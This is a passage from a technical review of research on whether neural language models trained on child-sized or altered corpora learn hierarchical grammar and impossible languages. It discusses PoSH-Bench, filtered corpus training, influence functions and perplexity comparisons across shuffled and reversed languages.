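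The text also differs in kind from a child's experience. Transcripts leave out intonation and whatever the speakers were looking at or doing. Yang and colleagues point out that blind children acquire language, so sight cannot be essential. But blind children still handle objects and take part in conversations, which no network in these studies does. Entrants in the 2024 BabyLM round could train on images as well as text, but none beat the organizers' baselines for that category.

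### PoSH-Bench

Yang and colleagues built PoSH-Bench (Poverty of the Stimulus Hypothesis Benchmark) to test several of the disputed constructions together, using networks trained on about as many words as a child hears, with and without direct evidence of those constructions. The training texts have 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. In the three smaller ones, about three-quarters of the words come from speech, including recordings of children's homes, film subtitles and adult conversation. The rest come from books, simple encyclopedia articles and short stories written by AI.

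For the three smaller sizes, they made a filtered text with no direct evidence for questions or binding, and an unfiltered one with that evidence restored at its natural rate. They also trained networks on Wikipedia texts of each size. The benchmark covers four constructions with 500 minimal pairs for each of nine subtypes:

- **Questions:** "Will the man who did read the book leave?" against the version that the linear rule gives.
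- **Islands:** "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" against "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- **Binding**, which determines what words like *herself* can refer to: "The boy said the girl likes herself" against "The boy said the girl likes himself."
- ***Wanna*:** "When do you wanna laugh?" against "Who do you wanna laugh?"

A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the lower perplexity. Yang and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs with three seeds each, plus a 5-gram model. These are the percentages of pairs each model passed:

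| Construction | Model | 10M words, filtered | 30M, filtered | 50M, filtered | 100M, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Transformer | 55.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 |
| | LSTM | 53.4 | 50.6 | 45.8 | 45.1 |
| | 5-gram | 60.7 | 56.8 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| Islands | Transformer | 68.2 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 81.5 |
| | LSTM | 74.7 | 79.0 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| | 5-gram | 58.3 | 60.8 | 61.4 | 63.9 |
| Binding | Transformer | 52.8 | 57.6 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
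| | LSTM | 49.8 | 51.7 | 55.4 | 75.9 |
| | 5-gram | 45.3 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 43.4 |
| *Wanna* | Transformer | 77.7 | 70.1 | 84.9 | 92.1 |
| | LSTM | 65.3 | 78.1 | 63.6 | 82.1 |
| | 5-gram | 77.4 | 79.6 | 74.6 | 73.6 |

Yang and colleagues emphasize that the transformer scored significantly above 50 percent on all four constructions after training on only 10 million words without direct evidence. They conclude that transformers can learn hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence alone, which challenges the assumption that the input is too poor for a learner without innate constraints.

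The scores on questions undermine this conclusion. The 5-gram model cannot represent a subject or a main clause, yet it got 60.7 percent of the question pairs right, compared with the transformer's 55.7 percent. Short word sequences must therefore favor the grammatical sentence in many of the pairs, so a score slightly above 50 percent is no evidence of a hierarchical rule. This is true even if the score is statistically significant, since with 1,500 question pairs 53 percent is already significantly above chance. The transformer also failed to improve with more text. After training on 100 million words, including the direct evidence, it scored 51.9 percent, which was indistinguishable from guessing. GPT-2, which trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7 percent, so a network of this kind can do better on these pairs.

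The transformer improved steadily on binding while the 5-gram model stayed below 50 percent, but a learner that simply matched *himself* or *herself* to the nearest noun would get scores similar to the transformer's. There are two subtypes of binding pair. In most pairs of the first, as in "The boy said the girl likes herself", the nearest noun is the right one. In the second, the nearest noun is right in half of the templates and wrong in the other half, as in "The girl said that the man who saw the queen likes himself." After 100 million words, the transformer scored 91.1 percent on the first subtype and 55.1 percent on the second.

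Islands are the best evidence that the transformer learned more than word sequences. After training on 50 million filtered words, it beat the 5-gram model by 9 to 14 points on each of the three subtypes, but it got only 41.6 percent of the pairs right on one of them, gaps inside relative clauses. In another subtype, half of the templates contrast *that* with *whether*, and *that* is much more common. The four-way design that Wilcox and colleagues used would have removed the advantage this difference in frequency gives.

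The *wanna* pairs are hard to interpret for a different reason. Linguists want to explain why speakers can say "Who do you want to laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?" Yang and colleagues avoided that comparison because *want to* is far more frequent than *wanna*. A network can get their pairs right just by learning that *who* rarely goes with verbs like *laugh*.

Removing the direct evidence from the training text had little overall effect on transformers. On questions, after 10 million words, they scored 55.7 percent without the direct evidence and 55.0 percent with it. On binding, after 50 million words, they scored 65.1 percent without it and 62.1 percent with it. Yang and colleagues infer that direct evidence has a limited effect. For questions, however, the comparison could not have shown much, because the transformers had hardly learned the rule even with the direct evidence,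 so removing it could not have lowered their scores much.

Yang and colleagues also write that networks trained on the child-like texts outperformed Wikipedia-trained networks on questions, binding and *wanna*. But their own scores for questions show the opposite, with the Wikipedia-trained transformer ahead at every training size (60.4 percent against 51.9 at 100 million words). Wikipedia's advantage fits what Qin and colleagues found about center-embedded sentences. Sentences average 23 words in the Wikipedia texts and only 7 or 8 in the child-like texts, so the Wikipedia sentences have more room for relative clauses inside their subjects.

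### Three added biases

Yang and colleagues then tested three biases that might help small transformers learn from 10 million words. One group of models trained first on strings of nested brackets, to encourage hierarchical processing without any linguistic rules. Another learned to direct its attention according to each sentence's grammatical structure, which an automatic parser supplied. The last group had a limited memory that grew during training, based on the hypothesis that children learn grammar more easily because they can hold only a few words in mind.

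The memory limit lowers a word's attention score in proportion to its distance. In training pass t, a word d positions back loses d × rᵗ points, where r = 0.6. For a word 10 positions back, the penalty is 6 points in the first pass, 0.8 in the fifth and 0.06 in the tenth. Since attention depends on the exponential of the score, the first-pass penalty cuts the word's weight relative to the current word by a factor of about 400, while the tenth-pass penalty hardly changes it.

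Parser-guided attention gave the best results on BLiMP and two other general benchmarks, and the memory limit came second. On PoSH-Bench the differences were smaller and less consistent. Parser-guided attention helped with questions and binding, while the brackets and memory limit together helped with islands. Like McCoy and colleagues' tree-structured networks, the parser-guided networks received an analysis that a child has to work out, so their success is weak support for nativism. Yang and colleagues suggest that learners may need several biases at once, but note that building in the same biases differently might change the results.

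### Removing a rare construction

The removal design is more informative when a network has clearly learned the construction. In 2024 Abhinav Patil and colleagues applied it to 15 phenomena from BLiMP, calling it filtered corpus training. For each phenomenon, they wrote a rule to find the sentences containing it, deleted them from a Wikipedia text, and trained LSTMs and transformers on the rest. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* that the removals generally had modest effects. Patil and colleagues' LSTMs generalized about as well as their transformers, although the transformers predicted ordinary text better.

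This showed that indirect evidence was enough for much of what the networks knew, but it didn't show which sentences provided that evidence. Misra and Mahowald investigated that question for one construction, found in phrases like "a beautiful five days". These phrases are odd because the adjective comes before the number and *a* normally goes with singular nouns. They found 2,448 examples in the 100-million-word BabyLM text, about 0.02 percent of its utterances.

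Their test compares each correct phrase with four altered versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a beautiful days". To keep common words from deciding the outcome, they score a phrase C by how much more probable the network makes it than word frequencies alone would:

score(C) = (1/|C|) × log [P_network(C | preceding words) / P_frequency(C)]

Here |C| is the length of the phrase, and P_frequency is the product of the overall frequencies of its words. A network passes an item only if the correct phrase scores higher than all four altered versions.

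Transformers trained on the full text passed about 70 percent of 2,027 items. New transformers trained with all 2,448 examples removed still passed 47 percent. Models that tracked sequences of two or four words passed none. Each item compares one correct phrase with four others, so a network that ranked the five at random would pass 20 percent of the time, well below 47 percent. Misra and Mahowald put chance performance lower, at 6.25 percent, because they treat the four comparisons as independent coin tosses, but all four involve the same correct phrase.

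They also tested whether networks would learn any unusual word order equally well. In one training text, they changed every example of the construction to an order like "five beautiful a days". Transformers trained on this text scored only 37 percent on the test for that order, but 43 percent on the equivalent test for "a beautiful five days", an order they had not seen. Something else in the English text must therefore have supported the real construction.

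To find out what it was, they removed other constructions along with the original examples, adding more of the remaining sentences to keep the total amount of text constant:

| Also removed | Number of cases | Effect on "a beautiful five days" |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases like "the beautiful five days" | 15,781 | almost none |
| Plural measurements treated as singular ("a few days", "five miles is a long way") | 62,744 or more | large drop |
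| Enough cases of *a* plus adjective to make them no more common than *a* plus number | 571,874 | large drop |
| Random sentences | 571,874 | smaller drop |

Removing phrases such as "a few days is all we need" made unseen examples of the construction 36.5 percent less probable on average. Removing the phrases that look most like the construction, with *the* in place of *a*, made almost no difference. The effects were generally weaker when the original examples stayed in the text.

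The kind of direct evidence mattered as well as the amount. Misra and Mahowald split the 2,448 examples into two halves, one with more varied words than the other. Networks generalized better after training on the more varied half, except when only the numbers varied.

These results weaken the general assumption that learning a construction requires examples of it. They do not refute a specific nativist claim, because nobody has proposed an innate rule for "a beautiful five days". The most useful related phrases were at least 25 times as common as the construction itself, which suggests that counts of deciding sentences may be a poor guide to what a learner can work out.

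Qing Yao and colleagues (2025) found a similar mixture of influences in a case where both options are grammatical. English speakers can say "gave Mary the book" or "gave the book to Mary", and they tend to put shorter phrases and people first. Yao and colleagues removed either these sentences or the ordering pattern in them from texts, then trained small networks on what remained. This direct evidence affected the networks' preferences, but without it they still had some preference for putting short phrases first. Other sentences also tend to put short phrases before long ones, and changing that tendency in the training text changed the networks' preferences too.

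### Adding sentences with invented words

Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, took the opposite approach and added evidence. They put sentences with invented words into 16 million words of Wikipedia, so that they knew exactly how often the network had seen each word. They then trained small masked models and tested whether these had learned the word's grammatical properties. With *wug* as the invented word, the test might compare "Wug has devoted herself" with "Wug has devoted himself". The added sentences were of three kinds:

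- **Direct:** the correct test sentence itself, "Wug has devoted herself."
- **Different words:** "Wug is painting herself."
- **Different structure:** "Wug judges her work."

Each kind of evidence appeared between 1 and 100 times. Direct evidence generally helped in all seven phenomena tested. Sentences with different words helped in only about half, and sentences with a different structure rarely helped.

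In one case, more evidence made the networks worse at learning that a made-up verb, *wug*, takes an object. A person could infer this from "Every lion hunts what no prey can wug", where *what* stands for the object of *wug*. But *wug* is the last word of the sentence, and the networks apparently learned that nothing should follow it. As they saw more such sentences, they became less likely to prefer "Some trees wugged the car" to "Some trees wugged".

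These results seem to conflict with those of Misra and Mahowald, but the tasks are different. Oba and colleagues required a network to learn the properties of one new word from at most 100 sentences. Misra and Mahowald's networks could learn about a pattern of familiar words from tens of thousands of related phrases. The invented words were also harder than necessary, because each was an arbitrary symbol with no plural ending. When Oba and colleagues added plural endings, accuracy on pairs like *this* and *these* rose from 47.0 to 80.5 percent before the network had seen the new word. Their findings are good evidence that small networks use some indirect evidence poorly, but they don't show that the networks cannot use it.

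### What filters miss and what else they remove

All the removal studies depend on finding the sentences to remove. If a filter misses some, the network may learn from direct evidence that the researchers believe is gone. Misra and Mahowald checked their filter against 18 hand-identified examples, and it found 17. They then simulated missed sentences by leaving 300 examples of an artificial word order in the text, and the results hardly changed. They call 300 a conservative allowance, but a sample of 18 is too small to rule out a miss rate of about 27 percent, which would mean some 900 missed examples. Even so, since 300 made almost no difference, a few hundred more probably wouldn't explain a score of 47 percent.

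Yang and colleagues inspected 1,000 of the roughly 11,000 remaining questions with at least two auxiliaries and found no direct evidence. For binding, they found six cases in 1,000, such as "People like her don't often get themselves murdered." They estimate that about 30 such sentences remained among 1.5 million, probably too few to matter.

Their question filter has the opposite weakness and removes too many questions. It removes any question in which a subject comes before a relative clause, even if the clause doesn't belong to that subject. As they describe it, the filter would also remove "Do you know the boy who is crying?", where the clause belongs to the object and the question fits both rules. The 0.22 percent they report as direct evidence is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a count of the sentences that decide between the rules. Yang and colleagues suggest that removing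 complex questions that fit both rules may also make the remaining text easier to learn from, which could hide the effect of losing the deciding sentences.

Removing sentences can also make other constructions relatively more common. Yang and colleagues suggest that transformers did better on *wanna* after filtering because questions with *wanna* made up a larger share of the remaining questions. This explanation is doubtful because the shift is tiny. If a tenth of all sentences are questions, removing 0.22 percent of sentences makes *wanna* only about 2 percent more common among the remaining questions. The 5-gram model's score on *wanna* changed even more, from 5.8 percent on the unfiltered 50-million-word text to 74.6 percent on the filtered one. Such a large gap between nearly identical texts suggests that scores on these pairs can depend on accidents of wording.

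Filters that rely on automatic parsers add another source of error. Dai and colleagues reused Patil and colleagues' filter for passives, but with a newer version of the same parser and slightly different preparation of the sentences. The filter then marked 4.30 percent of the text as direct evidence, up from 2.67 percent.

Even a perfect filter depends on a definition of direct evidence, and researchers define it differently. For some phenomena, Patil and colleagues removed a construction only when it contained words from the test. Under that definition, "It is not positioned to compete with those products" is indirect evidence that *those* needs a plural noun, because *products* is not on the test's word list. Oba and colleagues would also call this indirect, while Misra and Mahowald removed every example they could find, whatever words it contained. A claim that networks learn "from indirect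 evidence" can therefore mean either that they extended a pattern to new words or that they learned the pattern without training on examples of it.

Variation between seeds also makes small effects hard to detect. The transformers that Yang and colleagues trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia averaged 65.7 percent on *wanna*, with a standard deviation of 23.4 points across three seeds. With that much variation, three runs are far too few to detect a difference of a few points.

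### Finding indirect evidence with influence functions

Misra and Mahowald could only test sentences they already suspected were helpful. Dai and colleagues looked for indirect evidence without guessing in advance which sentences would help. They used influence functions, which estimate how a trained network would differ if one training sentence had been missing, so they did not have to retrain it millions of times.

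They first needed a measure of grammatical preference that changes smoothly, because a small adjustment to the weights usually leaves the number of correct choices unchanged. For each minimal pair they computed the margin m, the log probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, and turned it into a loss:

loss = −log [1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)]

The loss is 0.69 when the network has no preference (m = 0) and 0.02 when it strongly prefers the grammatical sentence (m = 4). Pairs on which the network is already confident therefore have little effect on the result. The estimated change in this loss from removing sentence i is

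influence of sentence i ≈ (1/N) qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

where N is the number of training sentences. The vector gᵢ is the direction in weight space in which the network's error on sentence i rises fastest, and q is the corresponding direction for the loss on the minimal pairs. If the two directions are similar, learning to predict the sentence also improves the grammatical preference. The matrix H describes how the average training error curves around the trained weights, which determines how far the weights would move without the sentence. For a network with 67 million weights, H has about 4.5 quadrillion entries, so Dai and colleagues used an approximation. They also adjusted the scores to stop sentences with very large gradients from dominating the ranking.

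The experiment used Patil and colleagues' 15 phenomena and had four steps:

1. Train five transformers on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, with different starting weights but the same order of sentences.
2. For each phenomenon, rank all the training sentences by their influence on one set of minimal pairs.
3. Set aside the direct evidence and remove the 60,000 most influential of the other sentences, about 2.5 percent of the text.
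4. Retrain from the same starting weights and test the new network on different minimal pairs.

For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the influential sentences did more damage for every phenomenon and every one of the five networks. The extra loss of accuracy ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Some of the results, in percent correct:

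| Phenomenon | Example of a correct sentence | Full text | Random sentences removed | Influential sentences removed | Extra loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | This goose isn't bothering Edward. | 92.6 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 3.2 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer. | 73.6 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 12.3 |
| *Ever* after *only* | Only Bill would ever complain. | 81.9 | 83.9 | 42.0 | 41.9 |
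| *Ever* in questions | Should I ever join? | 31.0 | 33.0 | 3.7 | 29.3 |
| Displaced reflexive | It's herself who Karen criticized. | 55.4 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 44.4 |

The influential sentences tended to share structure with the test sentences, not just words. Dai and colleagues also removed the 60,000 sentences with the most similar vocabulary, and this usually had little effect. In the 11 phenomena where a comparison was possible, the influential sentences met the structural conditions of the direct-evidence filter at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" was influential for sentences like "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves". In both, other nouns come between the reflexive and the word it refers to, but only the second has a relative clause in its subject.

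The effects were also fairly specific. Removing one phenomenon's influential sentences lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points, and related phenomena shared about twice as many influential sentences as unrelated ones. Both results are consistent with the networks having learned about particular parts of grammar from these sentences, rather than about English in general.

For five phenomena, Dai and colleagues could also remove 60,000 sentences of direct evidence, and this reduced accuracy less than removing the same number of influential indirect sentences. The comparison is biased toward the indirect evidence, because they chose the direct sentences at random and left others in the text. For agreement across a relative clause, however, the 60,000 direct sentences made up 87 percent of the direct evidence. Accuracy fell to 69.1 percent without them and to 64.2 percent without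 the influential indirect sentences.

The largest losses are the hardest to interpret. A network that knew nothing about displaced reflexives would be right about half the time, but the retrained networks were right only 6.3 percent of the time, so they had acquired a strong preference for the wrong sentence. Dai and colleagues took out the sentences that most favored the right answer, which may have left behind cues that favored the wrong one. Losses were generally larger for phenomena that the original networks had learned poorly. The test pairs also came from the same templates as the pairs used to choose the influential sentences, so some of those sentences may have supported a template's wording rather than a rule of grammar.

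Dai and colleagues did not check a sample of the influential sentences for direct evidence that the filters had missed. None of their 15 phenomena involves choosing which auxiliary to move in a yes/no question, and an encyclopedia is a poor substitute for what children hear. Dai and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis on texts closer to a child's input. This could identify any sentences that would let a learner work out the hierarchical rule without hearing a deciding question.

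## Whether networks learn humanly impossible languages as easily

The experiments described so far test whether networks can learn what children learn. Chomsky has another objection, which would stand even if a network learned English perfectly. In a 2023 essay in the *New York Times*, he and two co-authors wrote that programs such as ChatGPT "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". An impossible language is an invented one whose rules, by hypothesis, no child could acquire in the normal way. The argument runs:

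1. Known human languages share properties that many conceivable languages lack. For example, none has a rule that depends on counting words.
2. They share these properties because children's innate biases favor languages that have them.
3. A network learns languages with and without these properties equally easily.

Conclusion: the network lacks the children's biases, so it cannot explain why human languages are as they are.

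Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, quote an email in which Chomsky likened such a learner to a theory of physics consisting of the words "Anything goes". The theory is compatible with every law of nature, but also with everything impossible. (Xiulin Yang later led the PoSH-Bench study as well.)

### How anyone knows that a language is impossible

Most conceivable languages have never been found, and we can learn little about the mind from most of these absences. An unattested language is one that nobody has found. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) gives the example of a version of English in which speakers say every sentence four times. An implausible language goes against a strong tendency among known languages. Languages that put the verb before its object, as English does, usually have prepositions, while languages with the opposite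 order, such as Japanese, usually have postpositions. A language that mixed the two patterns would be implausible, but children could presumably learn it. Tendencies like this may come from historical accident or the needs of communication, as well as from learning.

Chomsky's argument requires that some languages be impossible for humans to learn, but the evidence for this is thin. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, explain why such evidence is hard to get. Migration and contact between peoples have shaped which languages we know about. Adults in experiments already speak a language, and this influences how they learn another. Raising children on an impossible language would be deeply unethical.

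Few experiments have tested whether people can learn supposedly impossible languages. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) describes one of the earliest, a 1993 study of Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages. Researchers taught him Berber and Epun, an invented language with supposedly impossible elements. Because Christopher was a single, unusual learner, his results cannot settle much about people in general.

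In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues scanned adults' brains as they learned real rules of a foreign language and invented "impossible" rules based on word order. Some of the impossible rules marked negation or agreement by counting word positions. According to *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), brain regions including Broca's area, which is important for language, responded differently to the impossible rules. But Futrell and Mahowald point out that the participants learned the impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. Learning both equally easily therefore does not seem enough to disqualify networks as models of people.

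A reasonable answer, given by Hunter (2024) in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, is that people may learn a simple counting rule in a laboratory by using mental abilities other than those children use for language. The brain scans fit this explanation, but it makes "impossible" a claim about how children acquire language naturally, which no experiment has tested. The main evidence that counting rules are impossible is still that no known language has them. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, accept that counting rules are unattested but say that linguists lack a solid theory of what is impossible.

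### Altering a text and comparing learning curves

To test premise 3, researchers apply the same change to every sentence of a large corpus, train one network on the altered corpus and another on the original, and compare how well each predicts new sentences in the language it was trained on. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* with the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus and the small version of GPT-2, trained from scratch.

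GPT-2 divides text into words and word pieces, and it splits *bookshelf* into *books*, *he* and *lf*. These are some of the altered versions of one sentence:

| Language | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English | nothing | He cleans his very messy books he lf . |
| Random shuffle | a new random order for every sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Fixed shuffle | one scrambled order for each sentence length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
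| Local shuffle | the same reordering within each group of three pieces | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Even-odd shuffle | every other piece first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Partial reversal | everything after a randomly placed marker R runs backward | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
| Full reversal | the whole sentence runs backward | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He |
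| Word hop | the verb's ending becomes a marker S, four words later | He clean his very messy books he lf S . |

The reversed and hop languages have their own control versions of English, because the extra marker could itself make the altered language harder to predict. The control for reversal contains the marker R but keeps the normal word order. The control for hopping puts S directly after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf".

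The usual measure is perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits. At an average of 4 bits per piece, the perplexity is 2⁴ = 16, as if the network were choosing among 16 equally likely pieces. Researchers measure perplexity repeatedly during training to get a learning curve. If the curve for English stays below the curve for an altered language, they conclude that English was easier to learn.

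For most of these languages, a gap between the curves must come from the learner. Anyone who knew the rule for full reversal could restore the original sentence, so a perfect predictor of English that also knew the rule would give each reversed sentence the same probability as the original and have the same perplexity in both languages. The random shuffle is different because nobody can undo it. A sentence of nine different pieces has 9! = 362,880 possible orders, so shuffling it could add up to log₂ 362,880 ≈ 18.5 bits of surprisal even for a perfect predictor.

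### From one language to twelve

The 2023 essay linked to a single experiment, reported in Mitchell and Bowers's *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* (2020). Their recurrent networks learned subject-verb agreement even in sentences with unnatural structures, including partly reversed ones. The weights that handled natural and unnatural sentences also overlapped substantially, which Mitchell and Bowers took as a sign that the networks' knowledge was unlike a person's. The experiment showed that networks can learn one rule in some impossible languages, but not that they learn every impossible language as easily as a real one.

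Kallini and colleagues found that networks learn humanly impossible languages less easily than English. They trained five networks on each language, and English or its control version had the lowest perplexity in every comparison. The random shuffle was hardest to learn, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local ones. The reversed languages came much closer to their control in perplexity, and the differences among the hop languages were small.

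The researchers also measured surprisal at the marker itself, because an average over all words can hide a difficulty with one marker. If one token in 20 is a marker and its surprisal rises by 1 bit, the average rises by only 0.05 bits and the perplexity by 3.5 percent. The networks predicted the marker best when it came directly after the verb, but they also learned to expect it four words later.

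Yang and colleagues extended the method to 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences, which total about 10 million words in English. Natural text generally had lower perplexity than its shuffled and reversed versions. The one exception was Italian, where swapping neighboring pieces lowered perplexity very slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. In French, Italian and Portuguese, some of the differences faded as training continued.

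They then pooled all the languages and found that perplexity only partly separated the natural ones from the impossible ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder to predict than locally shuffled English, and a simple classifier based on perplexity scored 0.75, where 1 would be perfect separation. This is a weaker test than comparing a language with its own altered version, because perplexity is an average per word piece, and a piece of Turkish is not equivalent to a piece of English.

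The evidence is more mixed for subtler changes. Yang and colleagues rearranged only noun phrases, producing sentences like "She enjoyed books three the fantastically interesting a lot", whose noun phrase order is not found in any known language. Such texts were no harder for networks to predict than texts with attested orders. All the rearranged texts had lower perplexity than natural ones, probably because they were more regular. Imposing one order on every noun phrase removes exceptions found in natural English, such as "a beautiful five days".

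A second test used pairs of sentences, one in the natural order and one in the rearranged order. The score was the percentage of pairs on which a network trained on natural text favored the natural order, minus the percentage on which a network trained on rearranged text favored the rearranged order. It was positive for both unattested orders in all four languages tested, which suggests that networks learned natural orders better. In English and Chinese, however, it was also positive for rearranged texts whose orders do occur in other languages, so the result in those two languages may reflect a difference between natural and artificially rearranged text.

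*Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested word orders that are implausible rather than impossible. Networks often learned these more slowly than plausible ones but eventually did about as well on some measures. The researchers caution that errors they introduced when altering the texts might explain some or all of the differences.

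### A study that found no systematic difference

Ziv, Lan and Chemla applied six perturbations to nine languages and trained GPT-2 on about 90 million words of Wikipedia in each. The natural language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, close to the 27 expected by chance (p = 0.892), and many of the learning curves nearly coincided. The results varied by perturbation, with natural text easier than locally shuffled text in eight of the nine languages but easier than fully reversed text in only two.

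Natural text was also easier in only two languages when the perturbation swapped the first and third words of every sentence. That change leaves most words in place, so its effect is hard to detect in an average over whole sentences. An earlier experiment by Ziv and colleagues on four languages had similarly found the swapped versions easier, though partly reversed text was harder than natural text in all three languages shown.

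Technical choices may explain some of the disagreement with Kallini and colleagues. Ziv, Lan and Chemla divided text at the spaces, so their shuffles kept words whole. In the other studies, shuffling could also scatter the pieces of a word, as it does with *books*, *he* and *lf* in the table. That makes a shuffled language harder to learn for reasons unrelated to syntax. Ziv, Lan and Chemla also used different training settings. They report about 81 hours of computing time for 81 one-hour experiments, so they apparently trained only once on each text. The curves are close enough that other random seeds could change which one is lower.

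They reply that a measure of learnability should not depend on such details. This is a good objection to any claim that networks in general learn natural languages more easily. It also counts against the claim that they learn both kinds with equal ease, because that conclusion depends on the same details.

Network size is another such detail. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, compared GPT-2 with larger models from Meta (Llama 3.2) and Alibaba (Qwen2.5). The table shows how much higher the perplexity was for each altered language than for its control:

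| Language | GPT-2 | Llama, 1 billion weights | Qwen, 0.5 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | Qwen, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 88.2% | 33.6% | 39.4% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 39.3% | 21.8% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Even-odd shuffle | 30.3% | 17.0% | 13.3% | 12.1% | 10.1% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 7.6% | 5.5% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Word hop | 32.9% | 14.5% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

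Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models master impossible languages by relying more on meaning and less on grammar. But the Llama and Qwen models had already trained on 9 to 18 trillion words and word pieces of ordinary text. The results therefore show how easily a network that knows English adapts to an altered version of it, rather than how easily it would learn that version as its first language. Size alone also made little difference to performance on the fixed shuffle, except in the largest model.

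### Locality, complexity and the missing comparison

Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 learns English more easily because it is biased toward languages with information locality, in which the parts of a sentence that help to predict each other tend to be close together. They attribute the bias to training on next-word prediction, and note that people may have a similar bias because they process speech as it arrives. *Language Re-generation* (2026) cites later research that identifies locality as the main reason networks learn some of these languages more easily than others.

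Locality explains much of the pattern. Shuffling within groups of three pieces moves no piece more than two places, and it did less harm than shuffling within groups of five or ten. Full reversal leaves every distance between words unchanged, and networks learned it almost as easily as English. The even-odd shuffle fits less well, because it puts neighboring pieces about half a sentence apart but was among the easiest of the shuffled languages.

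Locality could also explain why networks had more trouble with a marker four words after the verb, and this is the basis of Hunter's objection. The control language puts the marker next to the verb, so the comparison changes two things at once: whether the rule involves counting and whether the marker is separated from the verb. Human languages are full of separated words that depend on each other, and linguists find it striking that the rules for them refer to phrases and never to a number of words. Testing whether networks share this preference requires two languages in which the marker is separated from the verb, one with a counting rule and one with a phrase-based rule. Hunter proposes pairs such as:

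| Four words after the verb | After the verb's object |
|---|---|
| He clean the bookshelf with glee S | He clean the bookshelf S with glee |
| He clean it with a big S red broom | He clean it S with a big red broom |
| He clean the bookshelf that is S messy | He clean the bookshelf that is messy S |

A learner that favors phrases should learn the right-hand language more easily, even though the distance between verb and marker varies, while one that only tracks positions might learn the left-hand language more easily. The test is hard to build because researchers would have to identify the object in every sentence, and linguists disagree about some cases.

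Hunter also suggests putting the marker right after the verb in one language and, in the other, four words after the position where an auxiliary would go. The first language would have "He always clean S his messy bookshelf" and the second "He always clean his messy S bookshelf". This design requires less analysis of each sentence, but in the first language the marker always follows a verb, which could make it easier to predict for reasons unrelated to phrases.

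In December 2025, Kallini and Potts welcomed Hunter's pairs as new candidates for testing but reported no results, and no experiment published since appears to have used them. The noun-phrase experiment by Yang and colleagues is only a partial substitute. Their rearranged texts, which kept phrases whole, were easier to predict than shuffled ones, but this may be because keeping phrases whole also keeps related words close together.

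Bowers and Mitchell, who also ran the 2020 experiment, argue in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) that the languages networks struggle with are either random or more complex. Randomly shuffled text has no word order to learn. Under the fixed shuffle, sentences of five pieces follow one arbitrary order and sentences of six follow another, so a learner must in effect master a separate language for each sentence length.

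The objection is correct for the shuffles. A perfect predictor that already knew all the orders would have no extra difficulty with the fixed shuffle, but any learner would need more evidence to discover the orders. The objection doesn't apply to the hop languages, which add one short rule. But networks learned those languages fairly well, and the remaining difficulty could come from distance.

### Whether success with an impossible language is a falsification

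Bowers and Mitchell go further and argue that a network's success in learning an impossible language should count for more than its failure to learn one. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, a learning method that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others, so some invented languages should be hard for networks to learn. But if networks easily learn even a few languages that people cannot, Bowers and Mitchell argue, the networks are not adequate models of human language learning.

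Futrell and Mahowald reply that Bowers and Mitchell misdescribe the results when they say that Kallini and colleagues found only two impossible languages harder to learn than English. Every altered language was harder, but some of the differences were very small, so both sides have a point. Futrell and Mahowald also argue that a network's biases can be informative even if it can learn impossible languages. They want to know which biases make real languages easier to learn, and whether people share them.

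The appeal to the theorems proves less than Bowers and Mitchell suggest. The theorems imply that a network has weaknesses, but not which ones. If those weaknesses matched the kinds of language that humans don't have, that would be a substantial discovery. Their point about falsification would hold for the hypothesis that a network learns exactly as children do, if children really cannot learn the languages in question. Full reversal is a poor test of this because it keeps phrases intact, and some real languages, including Japanese, put many elements in roughly the opposite order from English. A counting rule would be a better test, but networks learned it less well than its control.

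Kallini and Potts would replace the argument about falsification with a research program in four phases:

1. Collect examples of possible and impossible languages.
2. Train networks on closely matched pairs of them.
3. Work out the networks' biases and state linking hypotheses, which are explicit assumptions connecting something in the network to something in people.
4. Design networks that separate the two groups better, and return to phase 2.

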